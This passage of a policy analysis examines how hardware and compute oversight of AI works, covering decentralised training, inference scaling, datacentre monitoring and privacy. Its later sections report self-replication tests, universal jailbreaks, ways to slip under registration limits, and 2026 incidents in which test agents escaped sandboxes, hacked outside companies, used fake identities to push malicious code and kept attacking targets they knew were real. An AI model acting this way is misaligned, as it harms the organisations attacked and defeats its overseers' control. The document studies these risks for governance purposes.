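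Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralised projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models. If both trends held, decentralised projects would catch up about five and a half years after December 2025. They would pass fixed legal thresholds much sooner. Starting from Covenant-72B in March 2026, twentyfold annual growth would take them to 10^25 FLOP in a year and 10^26 in less than two.

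There is little sign of that pace so far. The largest projects on Epoch AI's list in December 2025 had already used up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than Covenant-72B used.

Epoch AI doubts that decentralised projects will gather enough chips to match the leaders this decade. Its most modest comparison is with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins on people's own computers. At its peak speed, Folding@home could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, although Kryś and colleagues caution that such figures do not translate directly to AI training. A more generous comparison is with Bitcoin, whose network uses about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The owners of Bitcoin equipment expect to be paid, so decentralised training projects may grow that large only if they can reward participants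 equally well.

### What still limits the scale

Most household computers have too little memory to take part. Under DiLoCo, every participant holds the whole model, and Covenant-72B's parameters alone take up about 145 gigabytes at two bytes each, several times the memory of a gaming card. Lidin and colleagues therefore expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips.

Developers can also divide the model itself, as Pluralis did. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a method that goes further, with each participant training one block of the model separately. Toth and Oprisa's company is developing the method and has demonstrated learning only on small text tests. In their simulations, quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60 per cent of the updates arrived in time.

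Coordination is difficult because machines vary in speed or drop out, and participants may send useless work to collect a reward. Covenant-72B's software scored contributions by whether they reduced the model's errors and excluded those that scored poorly. Epoch AI expects developers to overcome these problems at larger scale too.

Training over the internet can require faster connections than most homes have. Lidin and colleagues assumed that participants downloaded at no more than 500 megabits a second. But by their compression figures, each update was about 2 gigabytes, so downloading every other participant's update within the 70-second pause would have required about 4 gigabits a second.

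Adding sites also wastes compute, because copies of the model that train separately update in slightly different directions. Using eight sites instead of one has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a third. Extrapolating from this, Epoch AI estimates that a run on 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single datacentre to produce an equally good model.

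Decentralising a training run does not reduce the number of chips it needs. Training Covenant-72B used roughly 135 to 160 B200s at any time. A run of 10^26 FLOP at the same efficiency and over the same period would need about 30,000 B200s, or some 4,000 participants with eight chips each. Even at H100 prices, each participant's chips would cost $320,000. The efficiency lost by adding participants would raise the total cost further.

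These costs discourage evasion but do not prevent it. In a study for MIRI (May 2026), Rahman modelled training runs that could exceed legal thresholds on hardware below proposed registration limits. The costs rose steeply with the size of the run. A wealthy government might accept them, but a small group probably could not.

### Whom each countermeasure watches

Governments could respond to decentralised training in several ways, which differ mainly in whose activity they record.

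| Countermeasure | Whom it watches | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Owners of clusters above a set size | Type, number and location of chips |
| Site inspections | Operators of registered or suspected sites | Equipment and sometimes the work it does |
| Rewards for informants | Members, staff and suppliers of a project | Whatever the informant reports |
| Traffic checks by cloud companies | Customers who rent many chips | Volume and destination of their data |
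| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | Everybody with a connection | Volume and destination of data, and possibly its content |

A registry would have worked well against Covenant-72B. A B200 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so each participant's eight B200s exceeded the limit of 16 H100s in MIRI's draft treaty. Every participant would have had to declare its chips and keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors could also look for undeclared sites, and Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal a hidden datacentre by its heat.

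Informants are especially useful for detecting decentralised projects. A project that needs thousands of strangers has to advertise, and any of them could report it. A company training a model in secret would involve fewer people, but engineers, electricians and chip dealers would still know something about it. Rewards would encourage them to report it, but would also encourage false accusations. Informants in an authoritarian state would risk far more than their jobs. Paid informants also appear in Bostrom's story of "easy nukes", where they report on neighbours who may own glass and batteries. Rewards limited to illegal AI projects would give people much less reason to spy on one another.

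Traffic monitoring is harder to limit. Kryś and colleagues suggest that regulators might detect a run divided among several cloud companies from the volume of data each group of chips exchanges and the internet addresses it contacts. They call this division *compute structuring*. If cloud companies checked traffic only for customers who rent thousands of chips, this would modestly extend the know-your-customer rules.

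If the participants used their own machines, no cloud company would see the traffic, and a government would have to ask internet providers to look for it on everybody's connections. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged compressed files through Cloudflare, which stores data for many other customers, so from outside the traffic could resemble a business backing up its data. If detection software wrongly flagged one connection in a thousand, a country with 100 million connections would have 100,000 false alarms, and investigators could clear them only by questioning people or inspecting their computers. Kryś and colleagues also think that developers could probably disguise the traffic, so the system would intrude on everybody and still miss the most careful offenders.

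Monitoring all traffic would meet the earlier test for mass surveillance, so a government that did this to keep control of training would abandon the middle path, giving up the privacy that was supposed to distinguish hardware oversight from Bostrom's Panopticon. A government that relied on registries, inspections and informants would keep that privacy but have to accept that some smaller runs would escape oversight. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised projects limit the scale of model that regulators can reach by watching large datacentres.

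Finding a decentralised run does not guarantee that anyone can stop it. Covenant-72B had about 24 active participants for every 17 whose work it used, so others could replace those who left. Kryś and colleagues warn that a network with no central control might leave no way to shut it down and nobody to hold accountable. In 2025 they found that no training system was yet fully decentralised. Covenant-72B still depended on one scoring system and on Cloudflare's storage, so a court order against either could probably have interrupted it.

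An outright ban on decentralised training would also have drawbacks. Kryś and colleagues point out that such training could let people contribute to a model without handing over their private data, and could give small groups some independence from the largest companies. A limit on the size of training runs would still allow both below the threshold.

### Phones and home computers

Registries stop helping if people can train dangerous models on devices that almost everybody owns. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is the main proposal that plans for this. It presents its Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, can barely imagine the Chinese government enlisting that many, and he argues that it could not do so in secret.

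The danger would grow if an economic boom led factories to make many more devices. Plan A therefore has a contingency for when consumer hardware seems likely to reach about twice its present level. Alexander expects it to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. Under the contingency, governments could cap production and let manufacturers trade permits, require chips that cannot train AI, or require such chips and cap only the older designs. Alexander describes the cap as a tax on buyers.

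Both measures apply to manufacturers, so neither involves watching anybody. They would still mean higher prices or less capable computers, and students and small firms that train harmless models at home would lose a useful tool. Billions of older devices would also stay in use for years after chips were redesigned.

The contingency may also respond to the wrong trend. Consumer hardware might double in a decade, but by the slowest common estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold every year. At that rate, training a model as capable as today's leaders would take 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of the world's devices after three years. That is still tens of millions of machines with too little memory and slow connections, so nobody could easily assemble them in secret. But the share would keep falling even if the number of devices stopped growing.

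Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argues more generally that AI compute is just distributed computing and cannot be governed separately from the rest of it. If he is right, any serious control of AI would become control of computers and networks in general, and chip registries would only be the first stage.

Mueller's argument does not fit the present evidence on the largest training runs. The developers of these runs, like the participants in Covenant-72B, depend on specialised chips that a government can restrict without affecting the rest of the internet. His argument is much stronger for a capability that people could train on ordinary computers, because governments could then no longer use chips and connections to tell dangerous work from harmless work.

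## Computing spent on running models, and what overseers would then see

Legal thresholds count the compute used to make a model. Developers can also get better results from a finished model by using more compute each time it runs, which researchers call *inference scaling*. A rule about training does not cover this extra compute, even if every large training run happens in a datacentre that inspectors can see.

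### Spending more on each answer

A model writes text one token at a time. Each token takes about two operations for every parameter the model uses, compared with about six in training. A model that uses 200 billion parameters per token therefore needs about 4 × 10^11 FLOP to write each token. A 500-token reply takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, less than a second of an H100's time.

The simplest way to use more compute is to let the model reason for longer. If it writes 50,000 tokens of working before it answers, the compute rises a hundredfold. OpenAI trained its o1 model to work like this and reported in September 2024 that it solved 74 per cent of the problems in a hard mathematics competition for American school pupils. GPT-4o, an earlier model that answered straight away, solved 12 per cent. Some of the gain came from o1's extra training rather than from longer reasoning.

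A developer can also run the model many times on the same problem. o1's score rose to 83 per cent when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and to 93 per cent when a scoring program picked the best of 1,000. The returns diminish quickly. In December 2024 an early version of o3, o1's successor, scored about 76 per cent on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, and about 88 per cent with 172 times as much compute.

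Several copies of a model can also share a job. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that a lead agent directing several others did 90 per cent better than a single agent on its own test of research tasks. The group used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Outsiders cannot check the result because the test is private, but its direction agrees with the other results.

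In a March 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI claimed that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By that rule, each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of capability, whether the extra compute goes to training or to running the model. This is better treated as a rule of thumb than a law, because "intelligence" has no agreed unit and OpenAI was arguing for more investment.

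Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten that the price per token of running a model at a given level of capability falls by about 98 per cent a year. At that rate, a result that costs $1,000 today would cost $20 in a year and 40 cents in two. Inference scaling therefore gives a few rich users early access to capabilities that many people will soon be able to afford.

### How developers divide their compute

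Developers now use compute for pre-training, reinforcement learning and serving users, and pre-training no longer dominates. DeepSeek put the cost of the reinforcement learning that produced its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, at about $294,000. That added only 5 per cent to the roughly $5.6 million it had reported for the final training run of the base model. When xAI (now SpaceXAI) launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that reinforcement learning had taken about as much compute as pre-training. Companies seldom publish such figures, so these two cases may not be typical.

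Reinforcement learning is itself largely inference. Serving users takes a great deal more, about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

The chips that train a model can also run a very large number of copies of it. The cluster of 32,000 H100s that could perform a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days could also run the 200-billion-parameter model above. If its chips achieved 10 per cent of their rated speed at inference, it could produce about 8 million tokens a second, enough for 160,000 agents each writing 50 tokens a second continuously. A training threshold does not distinguish a developer that does this from one that never runs its finished model.

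### What this does to training thresholds

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the effects of a shift towards inference on AI governance depend on where the extra inference happens. If it happens in deployment, when customers use the model, it would undermine governance by training thresholds, because training compute would no longer show what the system can do. The same model might be harmless when run with a dollar of compute per task but dangerous with $10,000.

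Ord pointed out that deployment-heavy AI would also be reassuring in some ways. A stolen or published model would matter less, because getting the best out of it would take many chips, and the first systems to match human experts would have less impact if each copy was expensive to run. The effects are harder to predict if developers use the extra inference inside training. They could have a model use a lot of computing to produce excellent answers, then train its successor to give similar answers with much less. Repeating this might restore the old returns to training or become a form of self-improvement.

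Suppose, for illustration, that using a hundred times as much compute per answer makes up for a tenfold cut in training compute. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP could then match one trained with 10^26, and its developer would escape California's law. Serving a million customers this way would be ruinously expensive, but someone who wanted only a few excellent answers, such as a group designing a weapon, could afford it. The loophole would therefore be most useful to the people the rules are meant to stop.

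Supporters of thresholds have good replies. Extra inference supplements training rather than replacing it, and training compute still explains most of the difference between models at the frontier, as Mertens and colleagues found. The companies with the largest training runs also tend to have the most chips for inference, so a training threshold still identifies roughly the right developers to question. Most importantly, a group that wants to run 160,000 agents needs as many chips as one that wants to train a leading model, so a chip registry would reveal both.

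Under the last reply, the hardware chokepoint still works, but people lose some privacy. A report on a training run describes the one company that operates it. A chip that serves users may process a patient's symptoms one second and a company's unreleased accounts the next. If governments oversee the running of models as well as their training, they move closer to people's conversations and to their work, a growing share of which passes through AI.

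### Plan A's monitored datacentres

Plan A starts with chips and runs into this problem. The AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. Until then, according to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments would raise a common limit on AI capability in the datacentres they jointly audit.

Plan A would monitor inference as well as training, because each government would need to know that the other was not training a forbidden model on chips that supposedly served customers. Inspectors would install *optical taps*, devices that copy the signals passing through a fibre cable, and re-run a sample of the recorded traffic to confirm that an approved model had produced it.

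In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critic of the AI Futures Project objects that this would give governments physical access to nearly all use of AI in readable form, making it technically trivial to spy on anything that passes through a model. Plan A forecasts that the whole economy will run on AI, so governments could see how people run businesses, design products and plan political campaigns. The critic compares this to a proposal to give the government access to every file on everyone's computer, and asks for any precedent where such universal oversight turned out to be justified.

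Plan A does include a safeguard called *zero data retention*, under which a provider commits not to store what users send to a model or receive from it. According to the critic, this safeguard would apply in tiers, each with a worldwide limit. The table divides each limit among eight billion people.

| Protection | Limit in H100-equivalents | Share of the total | Chips per person |
|---|---|---|---|
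| Full zero data retention, for consumers | 100,000 | One millionth | 1 for every 80,000 people |
| "Probabilistic" zero data retention | 100 million | 0.1 per cent | 1 for every 80 people |
| None | 100 billion | 99.9 per cent | About 12 each |

The top tier would be large by 2025 standards. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, and if half of them served its billion users, 100,000 could serve roughly 120 million people. The tier would be tiny in the economy that Plan A predicts, and the critic adds that only comparatively weak models could run under it. Anyone who wanted a leading model's help with a legal case or an illness would have to accept weaker protection.

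### Whether the privacy promise would last

The critic's more serious objection is that the promise of zero data retention is "completely detachable". Plan A has elaborate arrangements to stop either country from leaving the deal, but nothing comparable to make a government honour that promise, so governments could keep the monitoring and drop the privacy protection.

One of Plan A's authors replied that surveillance would be worse under nearly all of the AI Futures Project's other options, which are to sabotage Chinese projects, spend America's lead on safety work, race for superintelligence, or shut AI development down. He conceded that a shutdown was the only one that might plausibly be less frightening. Under Plan A, more companies in more countries would have leading models, and the public would see how developers trained them, which would make abuses harder to hide. He also wrote that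 the plan would still work if a much larger share of inference ran under zero data retention and open-weight models were not banned.

He accepted that the two governments might start with Plan A and slide into a more authoritarian version, but asked whether the same objection didn't apply to every other plan. Another participant answered that every plan has an otherwise identical version that gives more power to whoever carries it out, and that governments would choose that version because they would be the ones negotiating the deal. China, for example, would have no reason to prefer Plan A with its privacy rule to the same plan without it.

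The design of the deal supports this rejoinder. The off switches deter each country from secret training because it threatens the other country, which can retaliate. If Washington read Americans' conversations, Beijing would lose nothing, so it would have no reason to shut down a datacentre. The deal's enforcement protects the limits on training and leaves privacy to domestic courts, elections and the press, which are far weaker in China. The author's concession still matters, because a legislature could insist on far more private inference without wrecking the agreement.

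Alexander's defence in Astral Codex Ten is that the feared surveillance already exists. OpenAI's staff read the Canadian gunman's posts, though no chip regulation required them to. He thinks adopting Plan A's rule on consumer conversations is the only way anyone will ever end this monitoring. A participant in the discussion of the critique similarly argued that the US government can already, in theory, access conversations with commercial models and with open models run on rented servers.

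However, being able to obtain conversations in theory is different from tapping them directly. At present officials have to demand records from a company, which can ask for a legal basis or go to court. Another participant argued that, without good grounds, the government could now obtain a conversation only by lying to the company about its reasons. A government that controlled the taps could skip the request, and no outsider could refuse it. Alexander is right that the status quo is not private, but Plan A could reduce privacy further.

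The dispute also depends on how likely superintelligence is. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who thinks the plan violates "at minimum the spirit of the 1st and 4th Amendments", which protect free speech and restrict searches. Naam regards runaway AI as a made-up threat, though he would change his mind if he saw evidence of a sudden takeoff that people might not control. Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the threat seriously but doesn't endorse Plan A, replies that governments already violate the spirit of those amendments more severely and for worse reasons. He asks critics to compare the plan's restrictions with those that would follow a pandemic on the scale of Covid. The comparison is a fair challenge to anyone who accepts the danger, but worse intrusions by governments are a poor reason to add another.

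### The end of new open-weight models

The surest way to keep a conversation private is to run the model on a computer that nobody else controls, which requires an open-weight model. Plan A would stop companies in the United States and China from training new open-weight models after 2030.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and that users can bypass its safeguards by fine-tuning it or finding prompts that defeat them. According to Astral Codex Ten, the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable in 2026 over fears of hacking and terrorism, and allowed it back after Anthropic promised more safeguards. A government cannot reach a similar agreement over a model that is already on thousands of private machines.

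Alexander calls the ban a real loss of freedom, but gives several reasons to think the loss is smaller than it looks. People could keep the open models they already had. The best open models of 2026 cost more than $100 million to train. If leading models cost $10 billion by 2030, companies might stop giving them away even without a ban.

Plan A would instead make it compulsory to publish research methods, so that any company with enough chips could build a comparable model. The AI Futures Project predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Mowshowitz quotes Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and a supporter of open technology, who welcomed this openness. Alexander is less confident, because the US government could order foreign companies to block American customers and he expects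 they would comply.

Publishing methods spreads the ability to make models but does not let an individual run one unobserved. The critic notes that open models let a medium-sized company keep its work on its own servers and let customers choose specialist firms that sell private inference. He compares this to strong encryption. Most people never seek it out, but if enough do, using it does not mark anyone as a suspect, and the rest can switch to it if they come to fear their government.

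A defender of Plan A thought that few people would lose anything, since only privacy enthusiasts with technical skills run models at home. He expected companies in different countries to compete on privacy once they could no longer compete on capability. He added that European governments might insist on shared audits before trusting one another's AI with state secrets, and that ordinary customers could benefit from the same audits. The critic doubted that Europe would open such an audited service to foreigners. He also thought competitive open models were unlikely to survive anyway, but did not see that as a reason to stop defending them.

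Özcan and colleagues reject a simple choice between open and closed models, and inference scaling gives some support to a compromise. Someone using a published model on one computer cannot run thousands of parallel attempts or a large group of agents, so the model is less capable at home than in a datacentre. Governments could allow publication of models well behind the frontier and control the chips needed to get the best performance from them. But renting a few dozen H100s for an hour is cheap, and a determined attacker may need only a few excellent answers. Another participant in the discussion expected terrorists to engineer pandemics if the ban were dropped. One reply accepted that this would probably happen eventually and hoped that defences would be strong enough by then, which is a very risky thing to rely on.

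### Counting inference without reading it

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes optical taps on every wire between an AI cluster and the outside world. The taps would record only hashes of the traffic, so inspectors would not get readable text from them. An auditor could later demand the data behind particular hashes, which the operator would have to send to a sealed facility for checking.

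*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a similar system, in which inspectors pick a random sample and a sealed facility returns only an answer in a format both sides agreed on beforehand.

Random sampling works well for finding hidden training because a training run is so large. In the earlier example of a datacentre with 100,000 H100s, about a thousand samples would very probably catch a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP. If the datacentre served a billion people, each sample was one person's conversation, and conversations were of similar size, each user would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being selected. Inspectors would not need to read the selected conversations.

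Random sampling fails to catch dangerous uses because they are rare and small. If one conversation in a million is about building a weapon, a thousand random samples have a 0.1 per cent chance of including one. To catch 95 per cent of such conversations, a person or a program has to examine 95 per cent of all conversations. How much of people's private lives overseers need to see therefore depends almost entirely on what they are trying to find out.

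| Question | What answers it | What it reveals about users |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips are running models? | Counts and power readings | Nothing |
| Is anybody training in secret? | A small random sample, re-run in a sealed facility | Almost nothing |
| Is only an approved model in use? | The same sample and a hash of the model | Almost nothing |
| Is one customer running thousands of agents? | Billing records for large accounts | Names and usage of large customers |
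| Is anybody planning something dangerous? | The content of every conversation | Nearly everything |

Overseers could use the same equipment to answer both the harmless questions and the last one. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes its design as a versatile platform that could check whether a datacentre was running inference or training, whether it was using only permitted models, and whether it was avoiding forbidden uses. A treaty would have to fix the permitted questions in advance, and preferably build them into hardware that no single government could alter. Otherwise overseers could go from counting computation to reading its content just by sending the sealed facility a new request.

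Sampling also conflicts with zero data retention, because an operator cannot produce a conversation it has deleted. Inspectors could resolve most of this conflict by drawing the sample within minutes, so that the operator could delete everything else immediately. "Probabilistic" zero data retention may mean something like this, with a small random share of conversations kept for checking. Users would still have to trust that the operator had deleted the rest, and a secret copy would be hard to detect.

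Large groups of agents are easier to oversee because they need many chips, somewhat as a training run does. On the assumptions above, one H100 supports about five agents, so a customer with 5,000 agents needs about 1,000 chips, at a cost of about $134,000 a day if each chip rents for $5.60 an hour. A provider could report accounts of that size from its billing records. No private person would be on the list, though the provider would need to know who owned each account, since an evader could divide its agents among many accounts. A reporting rule like this would suit cases where a system outside anyone's control, or a hostile company, runs a huge automated workforce.

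It would do nothing about a single user who asks for help with a pathogen. Only checks on content can find that person, and AI companies already run some. One participant in the discussion of Plan A guessed that providers would keep a conversation only if it came from a strong model and a classifier (a program that sorts text automatically) flagged it as hazardous. If a billion people each had ten conversations a day and the classifier wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would raise a million false alarms daily. Staff could not review that many, so the provider would have to refuse the requests automatically or pass on only the most alarming. Automatic refusal is much less intrusive, since it can stop a dangerous answer without creating a record of who asked.

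## What hardware control can do once a dangerous model exists

Providers can refuse dangerous requests only while people need a provider to run the model. Anyone with a copy of its parameters, or *weights*, can ignore the provider's rules.

Overseers face three tasks: preventing a dangerous model from being trained, stopping one whose weights someone has stolen or published, and stopping one that acts on its own. Chip registries and compute thresholds suit the first. As *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes, rules about training matter less once a dangerous system exists, and governments then have to control how people run it.

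### The hardware that one copy needs

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes (GB) at one byte per parameter. An H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so one copy needs at least 13 chips. The real number is slightly higher because the chips also hold the text they are processing. Storing each parameter in half a byte would cut the minimum to seven, usually with some loss of quality.

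*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives a 2025 price of $30,000 per H100. Thirteen H100s cost about $390,000 at that price, or $520,000 at the $40,000 used earlier. The table compares the cost of running copies with the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run, at rents between $1.45 and $5.60 per chip-hour.

| Activity | H100s | Power | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
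| Running one copy | 13 | 18 kW | $450 to $1,750 |
| Running 100 copies | 1,300 | 1.8 MW | $45,000 to $175,000 |
| Running 1,000 copies | 13,000 | 18 MW | $450,000 to $1.75 million |
| Training for 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW | $1.1 million to $4.3 million |

The cluster that trained the model could run almost 2,500 copies of it. Each copy can do many jobs at once. Under the previous section's assumptions, and if the model uses 200 billion of its parameters for each token, 13 chips could support about 65 agents.

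Smaller models need much less hardware. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters runs on two H100 GPUs, which rent for $5 to $8 an hour, and models with about 30 billion parameters run on a single older A100.

### When one copy is enough

A single copy of a dangerous model is enough if the harm comes from advice. Thirteen chips could generate about 280 million tokens a day, as much text as 2,000 novels, so someone who wanted help with a pathogen would not run short of computing power. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports that novices in its internal studies could complete hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. The tasks were not weapons projects, but the results suggest that a few good conversations with a model can make a difference.

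Other harms require many copies of the model. A rogue system trying to outcompete companies or design a stronger successor would face developers with hundreds of thousands of chips. A thousand copies would use less than 1 per cent of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. To compete, the system would need so many chips that chip registries and customer checks could again be used against it.

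However, copies of a model are much easier to scatter than a training run because they can work without contacting one another. A thousand copies could run in a thousand places with no loss of efficiency.

Whether a cloud company noticed would depend on how the copies were divided among accounts. If providers had to report anyone who rented 8,000 H100s for a year, the equivalent of 10^26 FLOP, an account would need to run about 600 copies to be reported. At a tenth of that threshold, 60 copies would be enough. At a thousandth of the original threshold, providers would report an account running a single copy after seven or eight months, but they would also report thousands of harmless customers.

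### Stolen and published weights

Stealing a model takes far less time than training one. A one-terabyte model fits on a portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit a second could send it in a little over two hours. Slowing the links between groups of chips would not prevent theft. A limit of one gigabyte a second could cripple a large training run but would still allow the whole model to be copied in about 17 minutes.

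If a model were stolen, governments could search for the thief's chips, but the thief might be using too few to find. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, which is enough to run one copy of the model. On the earlier figures, Plan A tolerates a gap of 180,000 to 255,000 H100-equivalents in its register because secret development with so few chips would be slow. But the same chips could run 14,000 to 20,000 copies of a stolen model immediately.

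*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) separates *compute security*, which means knowing where the chips are and stopping smuggling, from *information security*, which means protecting the weights. A chip register can also support information security, because governments can use it to identify the sites likely to hold valuable models and require better protection there.

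Inspections could also make theft easier, because every inspector with access to a datacentre is another person who might leak something. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a similar tension in a world where states restrain one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. Security would have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see what each project was doing.

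If a developer publishes the weights, there is no theft to investigate, and nobody can recall the model or repair its safeguards. AISI reports that users can also switch off any separate monitoring.

Models that stay with their developers have weaknesses too. AISI has found a *universal jailbreak*, a method that defeats the safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it has tested. But a company that hosts its own model can keep improving the defences. In two AISI tests of systems released six months apart, the time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for harmful biological requests rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours.

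Hardware controls could keep a model's weights from being published only if governments acted early, for example by allowing a large training run on condition that the developer kept the weights private. Barnett and Scher expect that without much regulation, developers will probably release highly capable models openly.

### Models that copy themselves

A model that could copy itself could spread without anyone stealing or publishing it. In May 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere described a loop in which an AI system earns money, acquires resources, copies and improves itself, and uses the extra copies to earn more. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) recounts this as the "self-proliferation" threat model.

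AISI's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, breaks self-replication into four abilities: obtaining the weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a working copy on new machines, and keeping it running without people regaining control. AISI tested seven leading models on 20 groups of tasks, using simulated versions of outside services where possible. In 15 of the groups, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts at a task.

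The models were good at renting suitable machines from cloud companies, but they all failed a test that required passing an identity check with fabricated documents. They also struggled to set up copies that would last. AISI concluded that the models would have trouble using the ordinary financial system without human help, but it expected better image generation to improve their results on the identity test.

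By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60 per cent on 11 of the 20 groups, up from less than 5 per cent for the best model of early 2023. AISI still thought models were unlikely to copy themselves in real conditions, because the tests were simplified and a real attempt would have to complete every step undetected. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* adds that the institute had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. These findings are more than a year old, so they are weak reassurance about the models of late 2026.

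The results suggest that cloud companies could help by checking customers' identities, which would make it harder for a system to open an account. A provider that recognises a rogue copy can shut it down at once, but recognising one is hard because a customer who runs 13 chips around the clock looks like any small AI company. A system could also get around the identity checks by using a human accomplice or by breaking into the account of a customer who had already passed them.

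If a rogue system started with one rented copy and doubled every month, each copy would have to earn about twice its rent, or $27,000 to $105,000 a month. After nine months there would be roughly 500 copies, with a combined rent of at least $230,000 a day. Providers and banks would have a good chance of noticing payments of that size, especially if the money came from crime. But they would have to close all the accounts at about the same time, since any surviving copy could start again.

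*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* argues that even people with few resources may soon be able to deliberately release self-replicating models. It predicts that containing them will become much harder as the hardware they need gets cheaper.

### The incidents of 2026

So far, the clearest cases of AI systems acting outside their instructions have happened inside the organisations that build and test them. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. Agents running on the models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents were trying to solve the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also got into the systems of a company that uses the cloud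 provider Modal Labs, and into a user's account at another service.

An independent review found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for the review. OpenAI could redact their report, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to the conclusions.

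Knowing where the chips were did nothing to prevent this. The models ran on hardware that OpenAI was using for its own tests. At five agents per H100, 1,200 simultaneous agents would have needed about 240 chips, a tiny fraction of OpenAI's total. Neither power readings nor a compute threshold would have revealed the agents.

Because OpenAI controlled the machines, it could stop the agents, but it was slow to act. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. After another alert, the company took the affected software offline on 5 July and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet the next day and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity. OpenAI connected the two and began containment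 on 20 July. It has since deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and restricted researchers' access to it, according to Fortune (2026).

AISI had a similar incident the same month. It had given agents internet access on purpose and switched off some safety filters to measure what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that went beyond the agents' instructions, in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

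The agents acted on the internet for three days, starting on 25 July, before anybody noticed. AISI's security team received an alert on 28 July, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had broken into real organisations after a misconfiguration gave them internet access. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), two of the three models continued even though they had at some point identified the targets as real in their reasoning, and only the newest model stopped on its own.

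These incidents all happened in hacking tests, mostly with safeguards reduced, so they show little about how often ordinary products would behave this way. AISI also does not know how far its agent believed the situation was real. But the incidents show that possessing the hardware helps only if somebody notices a problem and is willing to act. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere. Such a switch would not have helped on 27 June, because the people who could have stopped the test saw no need to.

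AISI's own remedies were mostly unrelated to chips. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, then introduced tighter internet controls and live monitoring of tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute could resume most of its work by 1 October. Governments could require similar precautions as a condition of operating a large AI datacentre, and could use the chip register to identify which companies to inspect.

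### Which rogue systems hardware oversight can reach

The size of a rogue project largely determines whether officials could find it by looking for hardware, and whether they could stop it depends on who controls the machines.

| Case | Could officials find it through hardware? | Could they stop it through hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| Secret training of a leading model | Probably, if it needs tens of thousands of chips | Yes, by withholding chips or shutting down the site |
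| Thousands of copies rented from a few providers | Yes, from large accounts | Yes, if the providers cooperate |
| Thousands of copies in small clusters | Only with pooled customer records or a very low registration limit | Partly, since some copies may survive |
| Agents inside a registered laboratory | No, because their chips look like the rest | Yes, once somebody notices |
| One stolen or published copy | Rarely | Only if officials find its chips |

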